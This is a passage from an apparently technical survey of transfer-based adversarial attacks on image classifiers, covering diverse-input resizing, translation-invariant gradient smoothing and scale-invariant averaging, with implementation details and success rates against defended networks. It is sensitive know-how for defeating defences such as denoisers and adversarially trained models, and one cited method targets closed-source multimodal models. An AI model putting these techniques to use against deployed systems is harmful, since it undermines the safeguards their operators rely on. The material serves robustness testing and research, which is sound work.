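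"Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity" recommends setting the transformation probability p to 1 if the target is unlike any existing network, and to a moderate value if the targets may include the surrogates themselves. Its reconstruction of the 2017 competition, where some targets were also surrogates, used p = 0.4, and the attack's success rate averaged 73.0%. In a pure transfer test, success on the surrogate doesn't matter, so by this reasoning p should be 1 rather than the usual compromise of 0.5.

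That reasoning holds for large photographs but not always for small ones. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, repeated the experiment with MI-FGSM and single surrogates. On ImageNet, transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 kept rising with p, gaining 14.9 percentage points by p = 1. On CIFAR-10, which has 32-pixel images, transfer from an ordinary ResNet-18 gained 3.9 points at p = 0.4 but only 0.5 at p = 1.

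Taking more steps helps DIM but tends to hurt I-FGSM. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of steps from 15 to 31, with the step size fixed at 1, DIM's success rate rose on both the surrogates and the held-out networks. DIM with momentum also improved, except against adversarially trained targets. As the number of steps increased, DIM without momentum trailed the momentum version by less.

Some of this gain may have come from pixel values moving further. With a budget of 15 and steps of size 1, a pixel value needs 15 steps in the same direction to reach the limit, so additional steps let more values reach it. A second experiment kept the total distance constant by setting the number of steps to the budget divided by the step size. DIM's transfer then hardly depended on the step size, but DIM with momentum still did better with smaller and more numerous steps. DIM with momentum is therefore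 worth running for more than ten steps, at least against undefended targets.

### Surrogates on which DIM backfires

All the surrogates above had ordinary training, except those in the group attacks. Jiang and Chen found that DIM can reduce transfer if the surrogate is adversarially trained. They computed examples at a budget of 16 on two versions of ResNet-50 and tested them on four undefended networks, two convolutional and two transformers. With the ordinary version, setting p to 1 raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With the adversarially trained version, the same change lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7%, which was still higher than the ordinary version's 58.6%.

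A small amount of adversarial training reversed the effect on one target. Jiang and Chen used ResNet-50 models that differed only in the budget of their training attacks. Against Swin-B, a transformer, DIM gained 13.0 points when the ResNet-50 had ordinary training, but lost 5.5 points at a training budget of 0.5/255 and 12.5 points at 2/255. Against ViT-B, another transformer, DIM had no clear loss until 2/255.

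Jiang and Chen's tentative explanation is that resizing distorts every gradient somewhat but also averages away noise. An ordinary network's gradient changes direction considerably when the image changes by as little as one grey level. The average cosine similarity between the gradients before and after such a change was 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the adversarially trained one. If they are right, the adversarially trained network's gradient has hardly any noise to remove, so resizing mainly distorts it.

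They also warn that leaving DIM on with a robust surrogate makes the target look more robust than it is. The evidence for this is strong for undefended targets but much weaker for defended ones, which are the ones that matter when testing a defence. On CIFAR-10, DIM weakened one robust surrogate's attack by 6.8 points against an undefended VGG-16 but did not weaken it against an adversarially trained target. On CIFAR-100, where all the targets were robust, the effect was close to zero. Running the attack with both p = 0 and p = 1 is an easy precaution when the surrogate is adversarially trained.

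### What differs between libraries

Most vision transformers divide an image into a fixed grid of patches and accept only one input size, so they can't take the 330-pixel frame. Torchattacks avoids this problem by shrinking the image instead of enlarging it, then padding it back to its original size.

| Implementation | Size after resizing | Size the surrogate receives | p | Momentum by default |
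|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues' program | 299 to 329 | 330 | 0.5 | off |
| Torchattacks, DIFGSM | 90% to 100% of the original | original size | 0.5 | off |
| Torchattacks, TIFGSM | 90% to 100% of the original | original size | 0.5 | off |

The two approaches use similar amounts of padding, at most 18% of the frame in the original and 19% in Torchattacks. But objects in the images given to the surrogate are at or slightly above their normal size in the original, and at or slightly below it in Torchattacks. A smaller resize rate makes the transformation more aggressive, which isn't always better. In Jiang and Chen's CIFAR-10 tests, DIM reduced transfer even from ordinary surrogates at rates of 0.6 and 0.97, the two ends of the range.

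The defaults can mislead testers. Momentum is off in every row, and a tester who leaves it off would lose 28.4 points in the Inception-v4 test above. The last row is meant for gradient smoothing but has random resizing switched on, so a tester who wants to measure smoothing alone has to set its p to 0. Other code uses different values of p, such as 0.7 in Torchattacks' patch-wise attack and in Yuan et al.'s DIM.

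Several details of Xie and colleagues' program are easy to miss:

- It stores pixel values from −1 to 1, so its zero padding is mid-grey. In a library that stores them from 0 to 1, zero padding is black. How much this affects transfer is unclear.
- It draws one size, one position and one decision about whether to transform for a whole batch of ten images, so the images in a batch don't have independent luck.
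- It takes the surrogate's first prediction as the correct label, even if that prediction is wrong. This does little harm on images that the surrogate classifies correctly, but matters on an unfiltered set.

The measured benefit of DIM can depend heavily on the test set-up. For examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried on Swin-B, Jiang and Chen found that DIM raised the attack success rate from 40.9% to 54.1% with the Torchattacks library, but only from 23.9% to 24.1% with the TransferAttack library. They point to differences in step size, number of steps and image preprocessing. The library alone can't be the reason, because Wang and colleagues, who maintain TransferAttack, measured a rise from 28.1% to 45.3% between a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer in their 2026 benchmark. Reporting only "DIM, default settings" therefore doesn't give others enough detail to repeat a test.

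### Resized diverse inputs

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2021) makes three changes to DIM. The resulting method, RDIM, transforms the image at every step, so it doesn't need the transformation probability p. It allows a much larger frame, up to 500 pixels in the paper's experiments. It also shrinks the padded frame back to 299 pixels before passing it to the surrogate, so it works with networks that have a fixed input size.

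Because of the last change, RDIM gives the surrogate a smaller picture than the original. If the attacker enlarges an image to 400 pixels, pads it to 500 and shrinks the frame to 299, the picture ends up 239 pixels wide. Torchattacks gets the same result, apart from the details of interpolation, by shrinking the picture and then padding it. Its default resize rate of 0.9 corresponds to a frame of about 332 pixels, and a frame of 500 corresponds to a rate of 0.6.

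Larger frames improve transfer only when combined with gradient smoothing, the translation-invariant method (TI). Zou and colleagues computed adversarial examples on Inception-v3 with frames from 320 to 500 pixels. As the frame grew, transfer rose with smoothing but fell without it, whether or not they used momentum in the unsmoothed attack. They attribute this to the rows and columns of zeros in the gradient where the resizing skipped pixels, and believe that a gradient with this pattern loses less information when blurred.

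With smoothing and momentum on, replacing DIM with RDIM raised the success rate on Inc-v3ens3 from 46.6% to 59.1%. Over four surrogates and six defences, the gain ranged from 0.8 to 13.7 percentage points, with no increase in running time. The gain nearly disappeared when the attack used all four surrogates together, with differences ranging from −0.9 to +1.8 points. RDIM is thus mainly useful to a tester who has only one surrogate and smooths the gradient.

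The same paper proposes a version called DEM, which combines the surrogate's outputs for five frame sizes, from 340 to 500 pixels, at each step. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DEM averaged 68.1% over thirteen models, including the surrogate itself, compared with 49.6% for DIM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM. But DEM processes five copies of the image per step, so it uses more computation than DIM.

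## Smoothing the gradient: the translation-invariant method

Momentum and random resizing, even combined, achieve little against a defended network if the attacker has only one ordinary surrogate. The translation-invariant method (TI) targets this case by blurring the surrogate's gradient before each step. Yinpeng Dong, first author of the momentum paper, and three colleagues introduced it in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*.

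### The observation about image regions

Class activation mapping produces a heat map showing which parts of an image contribute most to a network's prediction. Dong, Pang and colleagues compared these maps for three ordinary networks and four defences. The ordinary networks had similar maps, while the defended ones relied on different parts of the image. The researchers attribute this to the defences' different training data, or to the way they transform images before classifying them.

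This may explain why attacks on defended networks fail. An attacker normally computes a perturbation for one image on one surrogate, so the perturbation fits the regions that surrogate relies on and may have little effect on a network that relies on different ones. Dong, Pang and colleagues therefore looked for a perturbation that still works when the image shifts slightly, hoping it would depend less on the surrogate's regions.

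The heat maps illustrate the observation but do not measure it over many images. Even if the observation is correct, it may not explain why the method works, because the shifts are very small, at most 7 pixels in the main experiments. The last feature map of Inception-v3 is an 8 × 8 grid, so each cell spans about 37 pixels of a 299-pixel image, and a 7-pixel shift hardly moves anything from one region to another.

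### From 225 gradients to one

The attacker starts by replacing the loss on one image with a weighted sum over shifted copies:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i=-k}^{k}\sum_{j=-k}^{k} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y), \qquad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here T_ij shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, w_ij is the weight of that shifted copy, and k is the largest shift. With k = 7 there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, so a ten-step attack would need 2,250 gradients.

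Write G(z) for the gradient of the loss at an image z. To find how one shifted copy affects the original pixels, the attacker computes the gradient on the copy and shifts it back. The gradient of the whole sum is therefore

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(G(T_{ij}(x))\big)$$

Dong, Pang and colleagues then assume that a small shift of the image barely changes the gradient, so that G(T_ij(x)) ≈ G(x). Every term now contains the same gradient, shifted by a different amount, and a weighted sum of shifted copies is a convolution:

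$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(G(x)\big) = W * G(x)$$

The kernel W is the grid of weights. One gradient and one cheap convolution thus replace 225 gradients.

To support the assumption, the paper plots the average loss of four networks on 1,000 images shifted by up to 10 pixels in each direction. The loss changes smoothly with the shift. The paper concludes that a shifted image is almost the same as the original to a network, and that their gradients are almost the same too.

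However, the gradient can move with the image even when the loss is stable. If shifts had no effect on the loss, moving the image five pixels to the right would also move the gradient five pixels to the right, because the same features would matter in their new positions. Shifting this gradient back would give the original, so averaging 225 such copies would produce no blur. The blur appears only because the shortcut assumes that the gradient stays in place while the image moves. That assumption is less accurate for more shift-invariant networks, unless the gradient was already smooth.

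Real networks are not perfectly shift-invariant, so the true average gradient over shifted copies probably differs from both the original gradient and the blurred one. This difference doesn't make TI a weaker attack, but it makes the derivation a poor explanation of why TI works.

### What the blur does to a gradient

A one-dimensional case shows the effect. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, and the kernel is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The new value for the middle pixel is

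$$0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times (-0.1) + 0.25 \times 0.3 = +0.125$$

The sign has flipped. I-FGSM would darken the middle pixel, whereas TI brightens it along with its neighbours.

The same kernel leaves a constant gradient unchanged. It halves a pattern that repeats every four pixels, such as (1, 0, −1, 0), and completely removes one that alternates at every pixel, such as (1, −1, 1, −1). A filter that keeps slow variation (low frequencies) and removes fast variation (high frequencies) is called a low-pass filter.

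In a real attack the kernel is two-dimensional, and the attack applies it to each colour channel separately. It still takes the sign of the smoothed gradient, so the perturbation can have sharp edges, but the patches between them are larger. A 1 × 1 kernel makes the attack identical to the original.

### Three kernels

Dong, Pang and colleagues wanted larger shifts to count for less, because the finished perturbation has to work on the unshifted image. They compared a kernel that ignores this principle with two that follow it:

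- Uniform: every weight is 1/(2k + 1)².
- Linear: the weight is proportional to (1 − |i|/(k + 1)) · (1 − |j|/(k + 1)).
- Gaussian: the weight is proportional to exp(−(i² + j²)/2σ²).

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* omits the brackets around k + 1 in the linear formula, but its conference poster shows they belong there. The weights in each of the three kernels add up to 1.

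The following success rates are averages over eight defences, for examples computed on Inception-v3 at a budget of 16.

| Kernel | FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Uniform | 23.5% | 26.8% | 29.8% |
| Linear | 27.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| Gaussian | 24.8% | 29.5% | 41.1% |

Even the crude uniform kernel helped considerably. The linear and Gaussian kernels did better, especially with DIM, and differed little from each other. Dong, Pang and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel in the rest of their experiments.

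The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kernel's shape, because kernels of the same length blur by different amounts. The uniform kernel blurs the most of the three, so it may have done worse simply because it blurred too much.

### How wide is the Gaussian?

The paper gives σ = k/√3 and says this makes the kernel's radius 3σ, but the two statements conflict. With k = 7, k/√3 is 4.04, so 3σ is 12.1 pixels, well beyond the edge of the kernel. A radius of 3σ requires σ = k/3, or 2.33.

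Available code follows the explanation rather than the formula. The Torchattacks documentation lists a default length of 15 and a default radius of 3 standard deviations for the TI kernel. In the library's source code, the patch-wise++ attack samples a Gaussian at evenly spaced points from −3 to +3 standard deviations, which amounts to σ = k/3. An unrelated script on GitHub, *attacker.py*, spaces its points in the same way.

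The difference is substantial, as these values for k = 7 show. The last column gives the standard deviation of the shifts along one direction, which measures the width of the blur.

| Kernel | Weight of a 7-pixel shift, relative to no shift | Width of the blur |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 4.3 pixels |
| Linear | 0.13 | 3.2 pixels |
| Gaussian, σ = k/√3 | 0.22 | 3.4 pixels |
| Gaussian, σ = k/3 | 0.01 | 2.3 pixels |

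A kernel written from the printed formula therefore produces a blur about one and a half times as wide as a library's kernel does. A tester can tell which version is in use by printing the central weight of the 15 × 15 kernel, which is about 0.029 for σ = k/3 and 0.011 for σ = k/√3.

Sampling from −3 to +3 also means that very small kernels barely smooth the gradient. The patch-wise++ attack in Torchattacks uses a 3 × 3 kernel, whose points lie at −3, 0 and +3 standard deviations. The centre then has about 96% of the total weight, so the smoothed gradient is nearly identical to the original.

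### Kernel size

Dong, Pang and colleagues varied the length of the Gaussian kernel from 1 to 21 in steps of 2 and tested the resulting images on five of the defences. The attacks' success rate rose and then levelled off after 15, so they chose a 15 × 15 kernel for defended targets. They used 7 × 7 for ordinary targets, arguing that ordinary networks rely on similar image regions and so need less smoothing.

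These sizes apply to 299-pixel images. A 15 × 15 kernel would cover nearly half the width of a 32-pixel image, so testers working with small images should repeat the search.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Gradient Refining* (2021) notes that larger kernels also make perturbations easier to see. The budget doesn't reflect this, because it limits the change to each value and ignores how the changes are arranged. Two attacks at a budget of 16 can therefore differ noticeably in visibility.

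A fixed kernel also smooths the gradient in the same way across the whole image. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) points out that this produces the same adversarial texture everywhere, and that the texture is more visible in some regions than in others. It proposes a kernel that adapts to the local image gradients, and says in a footnote that the result is technically no longer translation-invariant.

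### Gains from a single surrogate

The main tests used 1,000 images, a budget of 16, ten steps and a 15 × 15 Gaussian kernel. Besides the three networks with ensemble adversarial training, the targets included five defences that clean or transform the image. HGD is a denoiser that won the defence contest of the 2017 competition. R&P is the random resizing and padding that later inspired DIM, and it came second. NIPS-r3 came third. JPEG compresses the image, and TVM (total variance minimisation) reconstructs a smoother version of it. These are the success rates for examples computed on Inception-v3:

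| Defence | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with TI | DIM | DIM with TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 20.5% | 35.8% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 17.4% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 47.1% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 9.5% | 25.8% | 13.0% | 37.4% |
| HGD | 6.9% | 25.7% | 9.7% | 38.3% |
| R&P | 8.7% | 23.9% | 13.3% | 36.8% |
| JPEG | 20.3% | 28.2% | 30.7% | 37.0% |
| TVM | 19.4% | 34.9% | 24.4% | 44.2% |
| NIPS-r3 | 12.9% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 41.4% |

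DIM in this table almost certainly includes momentum. It fooled the undefended Inception-v4 on 73.8% of images, compared with 47.1% for MI-FGSM, whereas Xie and colleagues found that DIM without momentum did slightly worse than MI-FGSM on that target.

TI smoothing nearly quadrupled DIM's success rate against HGD, from 9.7% to 38.3%, but raised it only from 30.7% to 37.0% against JPEG. It improved all three attacks tested, on each of four surrogates and against all eight defences, by 4.9 to 31.6 percentage points. Inception-ResNet-v2 was the best surrogate. With TI and DIM together, examples computed on it fooled the defences on 55.7% to 66.2% of images, and attacking all four surrogates at once raised the average to 82%.

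These gains must come from the pattern of the perturbation rather than from a larger total size, which may explain part of the benefit of momentum. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16 with or without smoothing, so the total size hardly changes, but TI still raised FGSM's success rate against HGD from 2.1% to 18.4%.

TI seems to help more when the attack takes the sign of the gradient. Under an L2 budget, where the attack follows the gradient itself, TI raised FGSM's average over the eight defences from 11.0% to 14.4%, compared with 11.8% to 24.8% in the sign version. For DIM, the L2 average rose from 14.6% to 24.6%, about half the gain in the sign version. One possible reason is that a sign step gives a tiny, noisy gradient entry the same weight as a large one, so removing the noise beforehand helps more.

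### Little gain on most ordinary networks

Against undefended targets, adding TI with the 7 × 7 kernel to DIM changed the success rate by between −3.9 and +2.8 points on other Inception networks and the second version of ResNet-152. It raised the rate by 8.4 to 11.9 points on VGG-16 and the original ResNet-152.

Image size may explain the split. VGG-16 and the original ResNet-152 normally take 224-pixel images, so the 299-pixel adversarial examples probably had to be shrunk before testing. Shrinking removes fine detail but leaves broad patterns largely intact, which would favour a smoothed perturbation. If so, testers have a reason to try TI on a target that resizes its input, even if it has no defence.

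With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Shu, Tu and Liu (2026), in *Spatial-frequency collaborative adversarial example generation method based on class activation mapping*, report success rates of 73.3% for DIM and 51.6% for TI on the undefended Inception-v4. On the defended Inc-v3ens3, the rates are nearly equal, at 31.2% for DIM and 31.8% for TI. Ranking attacks by their results on undefended models would therefore place TI far too low for someone who wants to test a defence.

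### Shift invariance or low frequencies?

The translation-invariant method could help because its perturbations tolerate shifts, as the name suggests, or because blurring the gradient removes its high frequencies. The second explanation fits the results on defended networks better.

It implies that smooth perturbations should help even when the attacker doesn't consider shifts, and that they should help mainly against defended models. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found both. Perturbations restricted to low frequencies outperformed those restricted to other frequency bands, so the advantage didn't come merely from searching a smaller space. The advantage was significant only against defended models. The leading ImageNet defences in the study were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models, which suggests that their robustness relied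 on perturbations being high-frequency.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) argued, plausibly, that denoising typically leaves the lower frequencies alone, so a smooth perturbation should pass through a denoiser. It tested a different kind of attack, which sends queries to the target. Against defended models, the ordinary version consistently failed to find an imperceptible perturbation, while the version restricted to low frequencies usually succeeded. The large gain from smoothing against HGD fits this explanation. The small gain against JPEG, which also discards fine detail, fits less well, but JPEG had stopped relatively few of the unsmoothed DIM examples, so there was less to gain.

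Other attacks produce smooth perturbations without relying on the argument about shifts. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, which predates TI, added a term to the loss that rewards smoothness and found that this improved transfer. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) filters the gradient and aims to remove noise specific to the surrogate. It splits the gradient into frequency components with a discrete cosine transform, multiplies each component by (1 − d)^p, where d runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, and transforms the result back.

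Tolerance to shifts may still matter in its own right. Liu and Wang (2025) found in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* that perturbations often stop working well when shifted relative to the image, and that those which tolerate shifts better also transfer better. The two explanations overlap, because a smooth pattern changes little when it moves by a few pixels. Dabouei (2020) combines them in *SmoothFool*, arguing that smoothness helps transfer by making the perturbation less sensitive to translation.

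Averaging over actual shifted copies, instead of using the shortcut, would help to separate the explanations. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave each of five methods the same number of random image copies. On undefended networks, translation was often second only to the resizing and padding of DIM, and more copies improved it further. Blurring the gradient, by contrast, has only a small effect on most ordinary networks. The networks and settings differ, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that shifting the image and blurring the gradient are different attacks. Shifting probably works much like DIM, by varying the input.

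The low-pass explanation has limits too. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained surrogates on low-pass filtered images and found that stronger filtering made their adversarial examples transfer less well. It concluded that an effective perturbation has to use a wide part of the spectrum. Unlike filtering the gradient, filtering the training images changes what the surrogate learns, but the result still gives reason to doubt that smoother is always better. *Season* (2026) also argues against discarding high frequencies. It separates them from the rest of the gradient and uses them to attack background textures.

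### Transformers

None of this suggests that TI should help against an undefended vision transformer. Such a target has no denoiser or adversarial training that a smooth perturbation could evade, and the blur discards part of the surrogate's gradient. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding TI to momentum lowered the success rate on three of four transformers (from 28.1% to 19.0% on Swin, for example) but raised it from 13.3% to 32.3% on the purification defence DiffPure.

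The assumption in the derivation concerns the surrogate, which in that benchmark was the convolutional network ResNet-50. The target transformers' patches don't affect whether the assumption holds, even though a shift of a few pixels changes which pixels fall into which patch.

Smoothing can still help when the surrogate is a transformer. *TESSER* (2025) computes its attacks on vision transformers and includes a term that encourages smooth perturbations. This lowered the share of high-frequency energy to about 45–47%, and the paper describes the resulting perturbations as more transferable. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) also links low frequencies with strong transfer across architectures, but it searches in a generative model's compressed image space instead of changing pixels directly, so its success may have other causes.

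It is safest to run the attack both with and without TI and report the stronger result for each target. The default momentum decay and resizing probability in Torchattacks differ from those of the combined attack in the original paper, but the example call in the documentation uses the paper's values of 1.0 and 0.7.

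## Averaging over scaled copies: the scale-invariant method and SI-NI-FGSM

The scale-invariant method (SIM) computes the gradient on several copies of the image, each with its pixel values divided by a different power of two, and averages the results. Lin and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as the Nesterov look-ahead, and SI-NI-FGSM is the attack that uses both. Unlike gradient smoothing, which adds almost no computation and helps mainly against defended targets, SIM multiplies an attack's computation by the number of copies but helps against both ordinary and defended targets.

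### "Scale" refers to pixel values

SIM scales pixel values and keeps the image at its original size, such as 299 × 299. A pixel value of 200 becomes 100 in the second copy, 50 in the third and 25 in the fourth.

SIM's scaling is easy to mistake for resizing, and a programmer working from the name alone could easily write something closer to DIM. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes SIM's premise as a finding about "downscaling the input image", which usually means making it smaller, although its formula scales the pixel values. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) uses "scaling" to mean resizing and therefore lists SIM among the methods that involve no scaling. Yuan et al. distinguish the two in a table that lists DIM's transformation as "Resize" and SIM's as "Scale".

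### Scaled copies as extra surrogates

Attacking several surrogates together improves transfer, but somebody has to train each of them. Lin and colleagues looked for a way to get more models out of one surrogate without any training. They call a transformation T loss-preserving if

$$J(T(x), y) \approx J(x, y)$$

for any image x with correct label y. Given a surrogate f and such a transformation, f′(x) = f(T(x)) is a new model that classifies about as well as f does. Lin and colleagues call this model augmentation. In their analogy with network training, it corresponds to data augmentation.

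Their candidate for T is division by a power of two. SIM looks for the perturbed image that maximises the average loss over m such copies:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} J\left(\frac{x^{adv}}{2^i}, y\right), \qquad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The budget applies to the full-strength image, which is the only one the attacker submits to the target. (The sum in the paper's own formula runs to m, which would give six copies when m is 5. Its algorithm stops at m − 1, as here.)

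The copies are useful only if the loss stays about the same while the gradient changes. Suppose a network were exactly scale-invariant, so that J(x/2ⁱ, y) = J(x, y) for every image x. Differentiating both sides with respect to x shows that every copy would contribute the same gradient. Averaging five copies would take five times the computation and give the same result as using the original image alone. SIM must therefore depend on networks being only roughly scale-invariant, despite its name.

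Averaging over five scaled copies also helps less than averaging over five separate surrogates. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes methods of this kind as an implicit ensemble whose members share one set of learned parameters. The members differ only in the transformation and in how the surrogate's early layers respond to it. If those responses are nearly identical, the gradients are probably redundant, however different the copies look to a person. Averaging also won't remove any quirk that the surrogate has at every brightness.

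### SI-NI-FGSM with five copies

Lin and colleagues use m = 5, which gives the factors 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. SI-NI-FGSM changes only the gradient line of NI-FGSM. At each step it scales the look-ahead point and averages five gradients:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4} \nabla_{x_t} J\left(\frac{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot a_t}{2^i}, y\right)$$

The attack then normalises this average, adds it to the running total and steps along the sign of the total, as before. A ten-step attack with five gradients per step computes 50 gradients. The attack reduces to NI-FGSM when m = 1. Keeping the scaled copies but removing the look-ahead gives SI-MI-FGSM.

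Averaging can reverse the direction in which the attacker changes a pixel. Suppose the five copies give a pixel gradients of +0.4, +0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Using the original image alone, the attacker would brighten the pixel. The average is −0.02, so at the first step, when there is no momentum yet, the attacker darkens it.

The formula takes each gradient with respect to the unscaled image xₜ. By the chain rule, this equals the gradient with respect to the scaled copy multiplied by 1/2ⁱ. Torchattacks does the same, but the ARES code from THU-ML takes the gradient with respect to the scaled copy and so omits the factor. This can change the attack considerably. For two idealised cases, the table gives the share of the summed gradient that comes from the darkest of the five copies.

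| Assumption about the surrogate | Gradient at the original image (Torchattacks) | Gradient at the copy (THU-ML) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly scale-invariant | 20% | 52% |
| Gradients at the five copies equally large | 3% | 20% |

In both cases the THU-ML version gives much more weight to the copy that least resembles a photograph. Success rates from the two libraries are therefore not comparable, even if a tester raises the number of copies in THU-ML from the default of one to five.

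### Evidence that the loss stays stable

To test the premise, Lin and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 ImageNet images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and measured the average loss of four undefended networks. The loss was stable for factors from 0.1 to 1.3, so they assumed the networks are scale-invariant within that range.

The smallest factor in their attack, 1/16 (0.0625), is outside the range, and the experiment did not test it. The next smallest, 1/8, is just inside. The fifth copy isn't necessarily harmful, but the experiment gives no evidence for including it.

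The test is also weaker than the definition requires. A loss-preserving transformation should keep each image's loss about the same, but the average loss can stay flat while the loss rises for some images and falls for others. The experiment also used clean images, whereas an attack spends nearly all its steps on perturbed ones. Recording the loss of each copy during an attack would be an easy way to fix both problems.

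### The gain over NI-FGSM

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding the scaled copies raised the success rate substantially:

| Target | NI-FGSM | SI-NI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| Inc-v3ens3 (defended) | 12.9% | 31.6% |

Averaging over scaled copies roughly tripled the odds of success on both targets. The look-ahead gave no advantage over plain momentum on defended networks in the fuller comparison by Wang, Lin and colleagues, so most of SI-NI-FGSM's value for testing defences probably comes from the scaled copies.

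SI-NI-FGSM used five times as many gradients as NI-FGSM, so some of its gain may come from averaging itself rather than from scaling. EMI-FGSM gives a rough comparison, because it averages eleven gradients per step without scaling the image. With the same surrogate, it came within four points of SI-NI-FGSM on Inception-v4 but was at least eleven points below it on Inc-v3ens3. The figures come from different papers, so they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that averaging accounts for much of the gain on ordinary targets and that scaling adds something against defended ones.

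*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) equalised computation in the other direction. It allowed every method only one altered copy per step, because any method that alters the input can be improved by averaging over several copies. Under this rule, SIM added nothing to an attack that already dropped random patches of the perturbation. The test is harsh on SIM, since a single darkened copy is not really the method that Lin and colleagues proposed, but it confirms that SIM's benefit depends on having several copies.

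*Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2023) compared DIM, gradient smoothing and SIM on undefended networks, adding each separately to MI-FGSM and computing examples on Inception-v3. SIM, with its usual five copies, fooled Inception-v4 on 67.3% of images, compared with 39.1% for DIM and 36.4% for smoothing. However, SIM needs a gradient for each copy at every step, while DIM and smoothing normally need only one, so an attacker with a fixed amount of computing time could run DIM or smoothing for five times as many steps.

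### How many copies help

Wang, Ying and colleagues also varied the number of copies, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and five undefended models as targets. SIM's average success rate peaked at five copies. So m = 5 was a good choice, even though the fifth copy's scale falls outside the range that Lin and colleagues tested.

Wang, Ying and colleagues blame the decline on copies that are nearly black. A sixth copy has a factor of 1/32, so even a white pixel, at 255, drops to 8. To avoid this, they spread the factors evenly between a lower and an upper bound. With the upper bound at 0.75, they tried lower bounds from 0 to 0.3, and 0.1 was clearly the best. That value agrees with the lower end of the stable range in Lin and colleagues' test.

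With bounds of 0.1 and 0.75, five copies are scaled by 0.1, 0.2625, 0.425, 0.5875 and 0.75. This version performed about as well as SIM with up to five copies. With more than five, its success rate kept rising while SIM's fell.

The upper bound mattered less, except that 1 did worse than lower values. Setting it to 1 includes the unscaled image among the copies, and Wang, Ying and colleagues suspect that this image's gradient causes overfitting to the surrogate. On large photographs, DIM also transfers best when the surrogate never receives the original image.

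The near-black copies may have had extra weight in these experiments. Wang, Ying and colleagues' pseudocode for their own method takes the gradient with respect to the altered copy, as the THU-ML code does, although their formula for SIM takes it with respect to the original. If they ran SIM the same way as their own method, the decline after five copies could be partly due to the missing factor. With the factor included, a copy at 1/32 would often contribute too little to weaken the attack much.

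Other transformation attacks show no such early peak. Liu, Ye and colleagues tested several that choose their transformations at random, using between 10 and 101 copies per step, and found that more copies generally improved transfer, though some methods levelled off. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (Yuan et al., 2021) also reports better transfer with more repetitions, for an attack that chooses its transformations separately for each image. Its success rate on Inc-v3ens3 rose from 69.9% with 5 repetitions to 75.7% with 10 and 80.4% with 15. SIM's limit thus seems to come from its fixed sequence of halvings, which soon stops producing usable images, rather than from averaging too many gradients.

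To get round the limit, *Admix* (2021) also adds a small share of a picture from another class before scaling, and averages over several such pictures. SIM is the special case in which the share is zero.

### Is batch normalisation the reason?

Lin and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that networks tolerate scaling because of batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts a mean from each channel of the network's internal signal and divides the result by a standard deviation. If a layer's input is halved, its mean and standard deviation are halved too, so the normalised output stays the same.

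However, this works only if the layer computes the mean and standard deviation from the images it is currently processing, as it does during training. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) explains that when a trained network classifies images, batch normalisation normally uses fixed values estimated during training. Subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation does not undo a halving, so the simple explanation fails for a surrogate in its normal mode. Batch normalisation could still have an indirect effect by changing what the network learns.

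The results from Wang, Ying and colleagues also count against the suggestion. One of their surrogates was VGG-16, which in its standard form has no batch normalisation, so SIM should have worked poorly there if it depended on those layers. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, SIM beat DIM by an average of 31 percentage points over the five other networks, compared with 26 points when the surrogate was Inception-v3, which does have batch normalisation. This evidence is indirect because it concerns transfer, not the stability of the loss. A direct test would compare the loss curves of VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation over the same range of factors.

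Training data may be a better explanation. *S$^4$ST* (2024) argues that networks tolerate resizing because photographs show objects at many sizes and training procedures randomly crop and resize pictures, not because of the architecture. Photographs also vary in exposure and contrast, and some training procedures vary these artificially, so the same argument could apply to pixel values, though *S$^4$ST* doesn't make that claim.

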